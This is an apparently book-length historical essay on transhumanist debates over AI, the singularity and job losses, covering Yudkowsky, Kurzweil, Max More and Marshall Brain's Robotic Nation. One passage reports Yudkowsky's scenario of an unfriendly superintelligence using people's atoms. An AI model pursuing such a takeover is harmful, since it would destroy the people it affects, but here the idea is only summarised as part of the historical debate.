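In late 2001 the Extropians were arguing on their mailing list about foreign workers and immigration. Yudkowsky (2001), disgusted by what he saw as xenophobia, tried to remind the list in *One humanity, all in the same boat* that transhumanism was egalitarian. He wrote that if the whole world were worth a quadrillion dollars and an egalitarian superintelligence created another quintillion, the old distribution of wealth would be like "ripples erased by a tidal wave". Divided equally among the world's six billion people, a quintillion dollars would be more than $160 million each, so it would hardly matter who had been rich before. But this conclusion depends on the superintelligence being egalitarian, because if it gave the money to its shareholders, the old distribution would matter more than ever.

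A month later Louis Newstrom worried on the list that people would need money to benefit from the singularity. Yudkowsky replied that only the Singularity Institute needed money. It would build an AI that grew into a superintelligence. The superintelligence would email DNA sequences to a laboratory and use the resulting proteins to start making self-copying nanotechnology. "Some number of hours later", everyone could get whatever they asked for, free of charge.

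On 28 December, Samantha Atkins asked what would happen in the years before then if the remaining jobs required skill and intelligence that only a small minority had. Daniel Ust answered that the best solution, "absent a Singularity and the plenty it might bring", was free markets and property rights everywhere. If such plenty did come, he said, it would be hard to predict what would happen. He ended by saying he had a lot of studying to do, unless the singularity got here quickly. Atkins objected that his solution "doesn't even address the question" and said that some of them had better think about what was coming before it came.

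The argument continued in January under Yudkowsky's subject line. Yudkowsky had meant "Singularity gradualist, in severe hard takeoff denial" as an insult, but Chris Hibbert cheerfully accepted the label. He thought the case for shared prosperity was stronger if change was gradual, because he believed technology had usually narrowed the proportional gap between rich and poor. He described workers who lost their jobs as "idle hands ready to work on the next thing" and argued that in a free society somebody would employ them.

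Atkins found this doctrinaire. She had highly qualified friends who had been out of work for months. She proposed a grant of about $12,000 a year for every capable adult who wanted more education. She conceded that an early hard takeoff might make the question irrelevant, but she considered that one scenario among several and thought education would be useful in the others. She also thought it was worth making good use of people's talents because they were needed to reach a takeoff of any kind.

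On 3 January, Lee Daniel Crocker gave her the most careful defence of the market. In his example, a family that once paid $100 for a handmade chair now pays $40 for a machine-made one, leaving $60 to spend on something else, such as a meal cooked by somebody else. Even if the family saved the $60, its bank could lend the money to a new business. Crocker expected automation to move workers into entertainment and personal services, as farm workers had moved into other jobs, with about as many people employed as before. He concluded that "we have a damned good system", at least until people turned themselves into self-sustaining solar-powered robots.

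This works as long as displaced workers can do something better or more cheaply than a machine, but Atkins was asking about people who no longer could. On 13 January Hibbert told her that there would always be something to do until everyone was happy, and recommended tiny loans to help the poor start businesses. Atkins replied that he was only asserting that the problem did not exist, and asked "what then?" if he turned out to be wrong.

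Crocker answered the next day that she had a "pathologically narrow definition" of a job. As technology made goods cheaper, people would need to do less to earn them. Filling out one marketing survey a month might pay for a comfortable life, and some of the rich would give to charity, if only to reduce crime. He thought that anyone with something to offer, "even if it's nothing but a promise to stay downwind", was very unlikely to starve.

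By this point Crocker had nearly conceded the issue. If a person lives comfortably on one survey a month, his income is closer to a basic income than to ordinary pay for the value of his labour, except that companies would decide whether to pay it. Cheap goods would not guarantee him a living either, because someone with no income cannot buy even cheap food, and rent might not fall.

Ust and Atkins both mentioned the singularity, but Hibbert and Crocker did not rely on it. Their confidence came from economics, especially the history of farming. In this exchange, as in the replies to Paul Hughes, people cited the market more often than the singularity when they dismissed worries about jobs.

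In April, Koch (2002) asked the list about unemployment in a world where the singularity never comes. In *The economy of the Singularity (or the failure to get it off)*, he imagined that superhuman AI proved too difficult, that governments banned it, or that the superintelligences all left Earth. Employees would then have to keep buying devices that connect their brains to computers to keep their jobs, while output fell and unemployment approached 100%. Koch wanted people to work on solutions rather than leave the problem to the market, which he thought copes badly with abundance. He gave the example of software companies, which lobbied for laws to create scarcity because copies cost almost nothing.

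A falling GDP is hard to reconcile with abundance, though Koch may have meant a collapse in prices or spending. His scenario still shows that the argument that AI would leave no time for mass unemployment depends on AI continuing to improve after it starts replacing workers. If progress levels off just below human intelligence, unemployment could last indefinitely.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as leaving no time. In February 2002 Robert Bradbury expected nanotechnology to affect society over ten to twenty years, unless a self-improving AI could solve the engineering much faster. Richard Steven Hack replied that ten to twenty years was short given how slowly society changes. If Hack was right, a transition could be too short for governments to adapt and still last half of someone's working life.

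### The decade that "does not exist"

The fullest version of the argument that AI would leave no time for mass unemployment is in Yudkowsky's message to SL4 of 29 December 2004. justin corwin, who was working on AI at a company called A2I2, had written an essay on what investors might conservatively expect the technology to be worth. He expected AI to develop in plateaus, beginning with the intelligence of simple animals. During this period, it would take over tasks that were too general for ordinary software but did not require a person. The range of these tasks would widen as AI became cheaper than custom programming and better at decisions that people used to make. corwin thought these years would offer the best opportunity for ordinary profit. Some time later, economic ambitions would disappear in a "general upheaval".

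Yudkowsky mainly objected that corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. If AI improved only as fast as people built better computers, Yudkowsky wrote, there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". But an AI still below human level might become able to improve itself and immediately go "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. In that case "this decade does not exist". The AI might also go FOOM after it absorbed the internet, or after it earned a billion dollars and the company's directors bought it a new supercomputer.

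The words "below human level" make this argument stronger than his 1999 one, which started with an AI able to replace programmers. A machine could be bad at most jobs and still be good at redesigning itself, so the runaway might begin before it had replaced many workers. But a machine might instead do routine office work for years while remaining poor at original research. The supercomputer case also includes a period, perhaps a short one, when the AI has already earned a billion dollars from others.

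In the same message Yudkowsky abandoned the idea of a prediction horizon. He was replying to corwin, who had written that any transhuman intelligence was "an absolute departure from human prediction". Yudkowsky said he "used to go around saying that", when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. He said he would start a friendly AI only if he had made a very strong, though perhaps abstract, prediction about its effects. In 1998, by contrast, he had answered "Mu" to questions about life after the singularity.

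So he had moved from dismissing the economic forecast because the future is unknowable to making a rival forecast, that self-improvement would probably be too fast for corwin's plateaus to matter. His statements about the missing decade all begin with "if", and he attached no probability to any of them. Elsewhere in the message he was less careful, describing a twenty-year period of gradual economic development as something "that people like to fantasize about" and slow improvement by human engineers as "a nice fantasy".

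### How sure would one have to be?

Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance of no interval and a 20% chance of a twenty-year transition with widespread job losses. The expected length of the disruption is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 years.

The four-year figure is an average over two cases, in which mass unemployment lasts either twenty years or no time at all. It helps people decide how much weight to give the slow case when they plan. If 500 million people lost their jobs, four expected years would amount to two billion person-years of unemployment. Even if the chance of no interval of unemployment were 99%, the expected length would be 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, and the total would be 100 million person-years. To ignore the problem, one would have to be almost certain that there will be no interval, or have something much more important to do.

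Yudkowsky warned corwin against counting the same doubt several times in this kind of planning. If a coin is weighted to land heads 90% of the time, the chance of three heads in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Someone unsure whether the coin is weighted should allow for that doubt once, not at every toss. Similarly, people who think superintelligence is likely should decide how likely, then plan for it without repeating at each step that it might not happen.

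He meant this as a defence of planning for a fast takeoff, but it applies equally to planning for a slow one. Someone designing an income scheme for a twenty-year transition should estimate the chance of such a transition once, then design the scheme as if it will happen. Objecting at every stage that a hard takeoff will probably happen instead would count the same doubt repeatedly.

His better reply was that he had something much more important to do. He told corwin that what mattered was "the survival of humane life". Building a friendly AI was hard, and somebody had to do it before somebody else built a self-improving one without the same care, which was easier. With six billion people alive, a project that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a thousand would save six million lives on average, not counting future generations. If the Singularity Institute had a realistic chance of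 doing that, it was right not to spend its time on unemployment.

That is an argument about priorities, and it would hold even if everyone knew that the transition would take twenty years. It was a reasonable criticism of corwin, who was building AI and had set safety aside as unhelpful for "this kind of planning". It is less persuasive as advice to everyone else, because a labour economist who stops studying basic income does not become able to design a friendly AI. The two problems may also be connected, since Yudkowsky had written in 1998 that a slow approach to the singularity might tear the social fabric and make war more likely.

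### The Anti-FAQ

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky divided ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Vinge's event horizon, and Good's intelligence explosion. He thought that the strong versions of these ideas contradicted one another. For example, nobody can consistently extend a trend past the arrival of superhuman minds and also believe that such minds make the future unpredictable. Yudkowsky belonged to the third school, so the argument that there would be no time for mass unemployment now depended explicitly on how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later debated the speed of a takeoff at book length.

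Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the subject of jobs in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, when unemployment was high after the 2008 financial crisis. He began with a simple economy that makes hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so thirty units produce ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same thirty units can produce fifteen of each. Some workers move from hot dogs to buns, everyone eats more and nobody is unemployed. He thought the same thing had happened when farmers fell from 95% of the population to 2%.

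He doubted that automation could explain why people were not finding new jobs after 2008, because it had not suddenly accelerated that year. He thought monetary policy, licensing rules and high effective taxes on low earners were more likely causes. Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States, yet its unemployment had fallen from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012. He had come to hold much the same view of present-day jobs as Hibbert and Crocker.

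For a future in which AI slowly passed the equivalent of an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, he deferred to Hanson's model, in which wages can eventually collapse. But his own guess about whether AI would ever cause mass unemployment was "a moderately strong 'No'". He thought automating most jobs would require advanced general AI, and he expected such an AI to improve itself far beyond human level before it had time to push people out of the economy. Businesses take a long time to adopt new technology, but that delay would not slow an AI rewriting its own code.

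More argued in 1998 that delays like this would make the singularity gradual. Yudkowsky thought they would protect people's jobs until it was too late for unemployment to matter. Both could be partly right, because a delay in hiring AIs protects workers, while a delay in building chips or running experiments slows the AI's improvement. The time available for mass unemployment depends on which delay is longer.

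Yudkowsky saw two possible outcomes after the takeoff. If the builders had made an AI that was nice to people, everyone would live happily. If not, it would use people's atoms for something else, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He rejected the idea of a superintelligence that sat in a bank's basement trading stocks for its owners, because it could get what it wanted more quickly without money. That may be true of a machine pursuing its own goals, but it doesn't rule out a machine that serves only its builders, which might leave everyone else alive but poor.

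A "moderately strong" no is also well short of the near-certainty that would justify ignoring the slow case. Yudkowsky could imagine such a case, in which AI advanced "far enough (but not too far)" to displace many workers in an economy already failing to find new jobs for people. He did not consider this the most likely outcome and did not expect it within fifteen years, that is, before 2028.

The essay assumes that lasting mass unemployment requires a machine that can do nearly everything. Holden Karnofsky later made the same assumption in *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. One commenter challenged the essay's assumption with the example of a good-natured boy with an IQ of 70, who can carry things under forty pounds but cannot safely work near machinery. The commenter asked how many job offers the boy would get if somebody took him down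 Main Street, and argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were now slowly replacing intelligence, which might be the last thing people had to sell. Yudkowsky called the comment the most impressive argument for that position he had seen. But he still asked why the boy could not do laundry, as people like him once had, since machines had not yet taken over that work.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied with a historical case, which Yudkowsky added to the essay. The machines of the industrial revolution began to spread in Britain in the 1770s or 1780s, but workers there did not see big wage gains until the 1840s. Cowen counted this as more than fifty years of labour-market trouble from automation. If he was right, workers can face decades of trouble from machines that have no intelligence. Another reader objected that steam power did not reach most industries until the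 1830s and 1840s, which would make the delay much shorter.

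## Kurzweil's dated forecasts and Max More's objections

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose companies made speech-recognition and reading software, put a date on the singularity and made forecasts for the years after it. Yudkowsky criticized people who extend trends past a point they call unpredictable, but this criticism mostly did not apply to Kurzweil, because he thought people could predict much of what would come after the singularity.

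### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that technology speeds up because people use each generation of tools to build the next. His main evidence was a graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, on 49 famous machines of the twentieth century. The vertical axis rose by factors of ten, so steady doubling would have produced a straight line, but the points curved upwards. He estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

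He explained the shape with a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N annual spending on computing:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. In the second, people gain knowledge faster when they have more computing to help them. If N stays the same, V grows by a fixed percentage every year. If N also grows by a fixed percentage, the growth rate of V rises too, and Kurzweil called the result a "double exponential". The solution he printed describes something slower, in which the growth rate rises by equal amounts each year. But the curve he fitted to his machines is a true double exponential:

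C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y. The exponent is −5 for 1900, which gives roughly one calculation a day, and 9.4 for 2000, which gives 2.5 billion a second.

To compare this with a brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in late 2023, and one cent does in 2037. By 2049, $1,000 buys the computing power of ten billion brains.

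Kurzweil knew that his estimate of the brain's computing power might be badly wrong, but thought it hardly mattered. If matching a brain takes a thousand times more computing than he supposed, the first date moves only from 2023 to about 2032, because on his curve computing per dollar is by then growing a thousandfold in under nine years. If it doubled every two years instead, the same error would delay the date by two decades.

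| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay in the 2001 essay | Delay in the 2005 book | Delay with a steady doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 15 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 24 years | 21 years | 60 years |

So a mistake about the brain is harmless only if the curve keeps getting steeper.

### 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil revised the calculation to estimate how much computing would reproduce what the brain does without imitating every neuron. Moravec had estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in a patch of retina containing 0.02 grams of neurons. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which suggests roughly 10^14 instructions per second. A model of how people locate sounds gave a similar figure, and a simulation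 of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, gave 10^15. Kurzweil used 10^16 to be cautious.

The agreement among the three estimates offers limited reassurance because all of them scale up from regions that handle the senses or movement. Kurzweil acknowledged that scientists understood least about the cerebral cortex, which does most of the planning and deciding.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025, or by around 2020 with specialised chips and the idle time of other people's computers. He allowed about another decade for the software, which he thought would come mainly from studying the brain region by region, and so forecast human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 he had already publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by then a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in a typed conversation.

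Kurzweil set a later date, 2045, for the singularity itself. In the early 2030s, he wrote, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new computers would perform about 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains together. He did not think this was a big enough change to count as the singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

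Kurzweil's choice of a billionfold expansion does not follow from the arithmetic. If he had chosen a millionfold expansion, the date would have been about four years earlier. His forecast is also of a quantity of computing, and he had conceded in 2001 that enough hardware would not by itself produce intelligence.

### Seeing past the event horizon

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes, so nobody outside can see in. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that some people thought it impossible to look past the singularity's event horizon and make sense of what lay beyond. He used the image too, but thought people have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life afterwards. He had found it hard to see beyond machines cleverer than people when he finished his first book in the 1980s, but no longer did after thinking about it for twenty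 years.

Kurzweil gave two reasons besides abstraction, which Hanson had also relied on in 1998. One was that the new minds would come out of human civilisation and, in large part, from the design of the human brain, so they would still be human in the ways that matter. This supports some forecasts about their abilities. It gives much weaker support to forecasts about their behaviour, because a machine could use the brain's methods of recognising faces without being kind. One such forecast was Kurzweil's prediction that the new minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed biological.

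His other reason was that growth would stay finite. It would look like a rupture to an unenhanced person of 2001, but people would keep up by merging with their machines and becoming cleverer. He told More in 2002 that someone would understand the changes at any given moment, though that someone might be a superintelligence. That would comfort people living through the transition, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to understand the changes decades in advance.

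In an email of February 1999, Moravec had tried to persuade Kurzweil that growth could, mathematically, become infinite at a definite date. He argued that inventions multiply one another's effects, so computing power (V) should rise much faster than in proportion to knowledge (W). If V equals W² instead of W, for example, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time, as it does in Sandberg's growth equation when φ is 2. Kurzweil agreed that his own assumption of proportional growth was too pessimistic, though he thought Moravec's first version was too optimistic. He concluded that "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" determined whether growth became infinite or was only very fast, and he assumed that real growth would stop just short of infinity.

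In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil explained the metaphor a little differently, as standing for "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence". On its own, this explanation sounds like Vinge's, but Kurzweil added that people would enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, and he gave the future of jobs its own chapter.

### More's doubts about a single date

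More had argued for a surge in 1998, and he defended that view against Kurzweil's equations in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange on Kurzweil's website. Like Lorrey in 1998, he pointed out that a prediction horizon need not have a fixed date, because it can move forward as people advance. He expected the posthuman transition no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

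Max More found Kurzweil's trends the most persuasive anyone had assembled, but he thought they described the invention of technology better than its effects. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades to change the world. He advised businesses, and had watched many of them fail with software for managing customer relationships. The programs worked, but the companies had not reorganised the work or changed what they rewarded employees for. He also thought that programming tools improved slowly, and that slow parts of the economy would hold back the fast ones. He could not model these obstacles, which might delay the transition by two years or twenty.

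Kurzweil replied that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last, and that companies that could not change would lose to those that could. He said two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trends, and he compared cultural resistance to stones that a stream flows around. He agreed that different parts of society advance at different rates but denied that the slow ones hold back the fast, arguing that people who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed down Intel.

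That is a good answer to when engineers will build a fast enough chip, but a poor one to when the chip will change how most people live, because some farmers still plough with oxen. Someone worried about jobs needs to know both dates.

Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while processing power per dollar doubled every year. At those rates, productivity would grow 16-fold in 24 years and processing power per dollar nearly 17-million-fold. If intelligence needs both, More was right to worry about slow progress in software. Kurzweil thought that copying the brain's design would avoid this problem, and said that researchers had already modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions.

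Kurzweil finally remarked that they were perhaps only five years apart, since he expected the singularity around 2045 and More's best guess was mid-century. But More had given a range of eighty years, and someone saving for retirement should plan very differently for a range that wide than for a single year.

More himself wrote that the difference between 25 and 50 more years of ordinary human life could determine whether it made sense to save heavily or spend almost everything. A forty-year-old who stopped saving in 2002 because she expected money to matter little after 2030 would be nearly seventy before she knew whether she was right.

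Max More also feared that a fixed, inevitable date would attract people who wanted to be saved and would leave the future to somebody else. He called them "Passive Singularitarians". He already saw "a distressing number" of advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. More was directly reporting that transhumanists used a forecast as an excuse, but his example concerns health rather than work, and he gave no names or figures.

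Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity. Yudkowsky, however, wrote in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), a message to SL4, that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the singularity and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". He was replying to Goertzel, who thought Kurzweil was helping by explaining the idea to the public.

### How the curve has held up

The most familiar objection to Kurzweil's method is that exponential growth always exhausts some resource. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answered that any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, but a new one takes over when the old one levels off. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019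 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He thought the laws of physics would eventually set a limit, but not in this century.

The reply shows that the trend can continue after one technology reaches its limit, but not that a successor will always be ready in time. Four transitions between technologies are not many to base a law on. The choice of machines may also exaggerate the trend, since computers often become famous for being unusually good for their time.

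Other critics objected less to the curve than to the certainty Kurzweil drew from it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed that his law proved the singularity inevitable. A contributor to Edge's *The Reality Club* (2002), an online discussion of his ideas, objected that the existence of human beings is hardly evidence that progress must continue. Max More similarly said that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of arguments for inevitability, especially those with a date. Kurzweil replied to More that scientific progress was too ingrained a habit for anyone to stop.

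In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and concluded that "we have kept on schedule". That gain equals one doubling about every sixteen months, but his 2001 curve implies a gain of roughly 200,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Growth stayed exponential, but its rate did not increase, and the 2045 date depends on that increase. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second takes thirty doublings. His 2005 timetable allows about thirteen years for them, but at sixteen months each they would take forty years, which would put the singularity in the 2070s.

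This is a problem for his arithmetic more than for his forecast of human-level AI, because companies can buy more computers and better algorithms get more out of each one. Kurzweil noted in 2024 that AI had learned to write essays and pass bar exams sooner than even experts expected, and he credited new algorithms and large datasets. Copying the brain region by region, the route he favoured in 2005, contributed little. But he had also suggested in 2001 that neural networks might learn by reading all the world's literature, which is close to what happened.

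Kurzweil has kept both dates. *The Singularity is Nearer* still puts the singularity around 2045, and according to its publisher's description, AI will pass human levels by the end of the 2020s. The size of the change he expects is harder to compare, because in 2005 he wrote of machines a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and in 2024 of people adding millions of times the computing power of their own brains.

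Kurzweil's economic forecasts did worse. In January 2001 he wrote that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble, that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth, and that the economy's growth rate would "continue to double approximately every decade". Starting from 3.5% a year, that would mean 7% after ten years and 14% after twenty. By Roodman's figures, world output grew by less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. Either the economy was not following the law of accelerating returns, or the obstacles More described slowed growth more than Kurzweil expected.

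### The moving ladder

Kurzweil discussed work in the 2001 essay and devoted a section to it in the 2005 book. He never said that its future was unknowable, and he reassured readers by citing history and his growth forecasts. He wrote in 2001 that for two centuries automation had removed jobs at the bottom of the skill ladder and created better-paid ones at the top. People had kept up through education, as spending per school pupil grew tenfold over 120 years and the number of college students grew a hundredfold. He also dismissed worries about paying for Social Security, because the official projections assumed growth of only 3.5% a year for the next fifty years.

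In 2005 Kurzweil expected machines to do "virtually all routine physical and mental work" within a couple of decades, but he did not predict mass unemployment. Factories and farms had gone from 60% of American employment to 6% in a century, and most people now created some form of intellectual property or provided personal services. He expected this to continue, increasingly in virtual reality and with help from machines connected to people's brains. He also expected molecular manufacturing to cut the cost of goods to pennies per pound, and the underclass to largely disappear within two or three decades. By the 2030s, he thought, there would be no clear distinction between work and play.

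He reported that companies with automated telephone agents needed up to 80% fewer human agents. He saw a further benefit in automating call centres because their staff turnover is high, but he did not discuss what the former staff did next.

The ladder works only while machines cannot reach its top. By Kurzweil's dates, that ends in 2029, when AI can match any human ability. His solution was for people to merge with the machines and climb too, but he placed the full expansion of human intelligence in 2045. That leaves up to sixteen years in which employers could use machines as able as people, while many people had not yet merged with them. Kurzweil expected the new technologies to spread quickly, with only a couple of years between early and late adopters by the mid-2020s. If he was wrong, as More's examples suggest he might be, workers without implants would face the competition that Hanson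 described. Yudkowsky denied that there would be any such interval.

By 2024 Kurzweil was taking the interval more seriously. According to a 2025 review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he cited a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63% of working time in developed economies. He thought half of that change could happen by 2030 if companies adopted AI quickly, whereas McKinsey expected it to take until 2045. He expected many workers to lose their jobs and be unable to retrain quickly. He also expected new kinds of jobs to appear, and enough wealth for a stronger safety net, including a basic income, for those who could not move into them. He recognised that an income does not replace the sense of purpose people get from a job.

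Critics still found Kurzweil too optimistic. A review in the *Diplomatic Courier* mocked him for waving a magic wand over people whose jobs robots had taken: "Poof. There will be new jobs." If the Cato Institute's summary is right, the review leaves out his remarks about retraining and basic income. David Honigmann's criticism in *The Spectator* was more telling. He called Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". A richer society can afford a basic income, but nobody can tell from a graph of computing per dollar whether its voters and politicians will choose to pay one.

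## Marshall Brain's forecast of robot unemployment and its reception

Kurzweil expected people to keep up with machines by merging with them, but Marshall Brain expected machines to take people's jobs first. Brain, a former computer scientist at North Carolina State University who had founded the website HowStuffWorks, published *Robotic Nation* in the summer of 2003. It was the first in a series of essays forecasting that robots would do about half of all American jobs by the middle of the century. Robots could do this without being superintelligent, as long as they could see and move about as well as a person and cost less than a car.

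### From a kiosk to fifty million jobs

The essay opens at a McDonald's, where Brain's children ordered food from a new kiosk in the play area. He had used four other automated systems that day, including a cash machine and two self-service checkouts, and he saw them all as early signs of a robotic revolution.

He assumed that computers would get about a thousand times faster every twenty years, so he expected a $500 games machine in 2020 to perform 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $1,000 home computer to match the human brain, which he put at a quadrillion operations per second, by around 2040. At his assumed rate, that hundredfold increase would take about thirteen years, which would put the match around 2033, several years earlier than he forecast.

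A robot with a fast computer still can't clean a bathroom if it doesn't recognise what is in front of it. Brain thought vision was the main obstacle and expected researchers to make great progress on it within twenty years. Moravec (1993) had been more hopeful in *The Age of Robots*. He thought a thousandfold gain in computing power during the 1990s should make possible robots with "reptile-like sensory and motor competence".

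Brain expected a humanoid robot to cost about $10,000 in 2030. It would replace three fast-food employees who each worked six hours a day, and pay for itself in four months. Even at the American minimum wage of 2003, $5.15 an hour, the three employees would cost about $93 a day, so the owner would recover $10,000 in 108 days. Brain left out repairs and electricity, but even a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in eighteen months. His forecast therefore depends much less on the robot's price than on whether the robot can do the work.

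Brain went through the 2000 census industry by industry to estimate how many jobs were at risk. He expected robots to take about 16 million jobs in manufacturing, 15 million in shops and wholesaling, 10 million in hotels and restaurants, 6 million in construction and 3 million in transport. That makes 50 million out of 114 million, or 44%. He called the total conservative and rounded it up to more than half. The list leaves out offices, schools and hospitals, where he also expected robots to work.

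Brain was less consistent about the pace. In the essay, robots start replacing people in large numbers around 2030, probably hold over half of all jobs by "2050 or so", and have left over half the workforce unemployed in 2055. In *Robotic Nation FAQ*, he wrote that they would take half the jobs within "just a decade or two", though in another answer he allowed twenty to thirty years. James Hughes followed Brain's text in giving the date as 2055, but that was the slow end of Brain's range. The pace matters to workers because employers shedding 50 million jobs over twenty-five years can do much of it by not replacing people who retire, while over ten years they would have to dismiss millions of people in mid-career.

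Brain also softened the essay after publishing it. In an early copy of *Robotic Nation*, he predicted that unemployment would be twice as bad as in the Great Depression, "and it will be permanent". The later version mentions only "the potential for 50% unemployment" and discusses the usual reply, that the economy will create 50 million new jobs. Brain asked what those jobs could be if robots were also working as cooks, drivers, nurses and teachers, and why the economy wasn't already creating them for the millions of people who would gladly stop scrubbing toilets.

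The second question is weak, because an industry that needs workers may appear only after some invention makes it possible. His FAQ contains better arguments. He pointed out that the machines of the industrial revolution needed human operators because humans were the only intelligent species, whereas robots would be a second one. He added that robots would also build and repair other robots. He was wrong to suggest that the scale of the job losses had no precedent, because most people once worked on farms. But farm workers changed occupations over generations, and they moved mostly to jobs that no machine could do.

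Readers of the technology site Slashdot posted over 1,400 comments on the essay in *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003), a discussion that began on 24 July. One reader pointed out that banks still hired tellers despite cash machines. Another replied that banks near him had cut their tellers' hours so much that most working people couldn't see one. Someone predicted that building robots would employ millions, and another reader replied, "Why not just make robots that work in the robot factory?"

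One reader argued from history that inventions had never displaced humanity. Another objected that growth curves pointed to a singularity within fifty years, after which the old rules would no longer apply and the outcome was "anybody's guess". He was using unpredictability to challenge a reassuring forecast rather than a worrying one.

### $25,000 from birth

Brain's remedy in *Robotic Freedom* was to pay every American citizen $25,000 a year. He thought the money would let people retrain after a robot took their job, start a business or write a novel. J. K. Rowling had written the first Harry Potter book while living on public assistance, and he suspected many others like her never got the chance. That October, in the newspaper commentary *Relax, Wage Slaves*, Brain (2003) offered readers the prospect of an endless vacation.

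With nearly 300 million Americans, the payment would cost about $7.5 trillion a year, three-quarters of the country's output at the time. Brain admitted that nobody could pay that at once, so he proposed starting with $500 each in 2004 and $1,000 in 2005, and reaching the full amount within one or two decades. He thought output would soon double to $20 trillion as people spent the money, but the payment would still take more than a third of it. He was also too confident about growth. Taxing one person to pay another raises total spending only if the second person spends more of the money, and it raises output only if idle workers or machines can meet the demand. An economy full of robots and unemployed people might well have both.

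Many of the funding sources Brain listed would raise little by comparison. He calculated that selling advertising space on the backs of banknotes would raise about $25 per person a year. Alaska's oil fund had paid each resident $1,500 in 2002, but few states have so much oil for so few people. Although he doubted that anyone would tax robot labour, he included a "robotic income tax" in his list.

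The serious proposals were heavy taxes on very high incomes and a national fund that would own perhaps 20% of every company. The fund resembles Hanson's advice to buy a spread of assets, except that people with no savings would also get a share.

Critics called this socialism. Brain replied that he was a capitalist who had started three successful businesses, and that companies can't sell anything to people who have no money. Martin Ford later made the same argument against Hanson.

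Hughes, then the executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, welcomed the plan almost immediately. In September 2003 he argued for basic income in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, and presented Brain as the latest in a long line of people to propose it. In 1964, a group of 34 left-wing intellectuals had written to President Johnson to warn that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. They wanted every family to receive an adequate income as a right. One of them was Robert Theobald, from whom Broderick had taken the idea of a guaranteed income.

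Hughes argued for basic income partly on grounds of fairness and partly on grounds of growth. Like Brain, he thought companies would need customers with money, which gave owners their own reasons to support redistribution. He contrasted Brain with Hanson, whose upload scenario he took to mean that people should live off their shares.

Hughes admitted that the 1964 group had expected the change too soon. The sociologist Daniel Bell had said so at the time, and had suggested that real evidence would be productivity and unemployment rising together across the whole economy. Hughes thought this was now happening. The United States had lost 2.7 million jobs since 2001, and productivity was growing strongly.

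That was reasonable evidence, but some of the jobs had gone to people in other countries. In May 2004, Brain wrote on his blog about the loss of nearly 700,000 manufacturing jobs around the Great Lakes. The newspaper article he cited, which the blog post *Robots* (2004) quotes, mentions work that had moved to China and Mexico. Whether jobs went to robots or to workers abroad matters to a forecast of what robots will do next.

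Hughes also quoted Moravec's plan from his book *Robot*. The government would tax the companies that ran the robots and pay the money out as pensions. It would then gradually lower the retirement age until payments "begun at birth" supported everybody. Moravec wrote that the money could go by other names but that calling it a pension was "meaningful symbolism". He described the result as a long, comfortable retirement for the whole "original-model human race". The plan requires no new institution, and a government could lower the age faster or slower as jobs disappeared.

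The weakness of gradually lowering the retirement age is that it helps older people first. If the age starts at 65 and falls by one year every year, someone who is 30 at the start will reach it at 47 or 48. If a robot takes her job when she is 35, she will need another income for more than twelve years. Brain's payment would start small, but she would receive it from the beginning.

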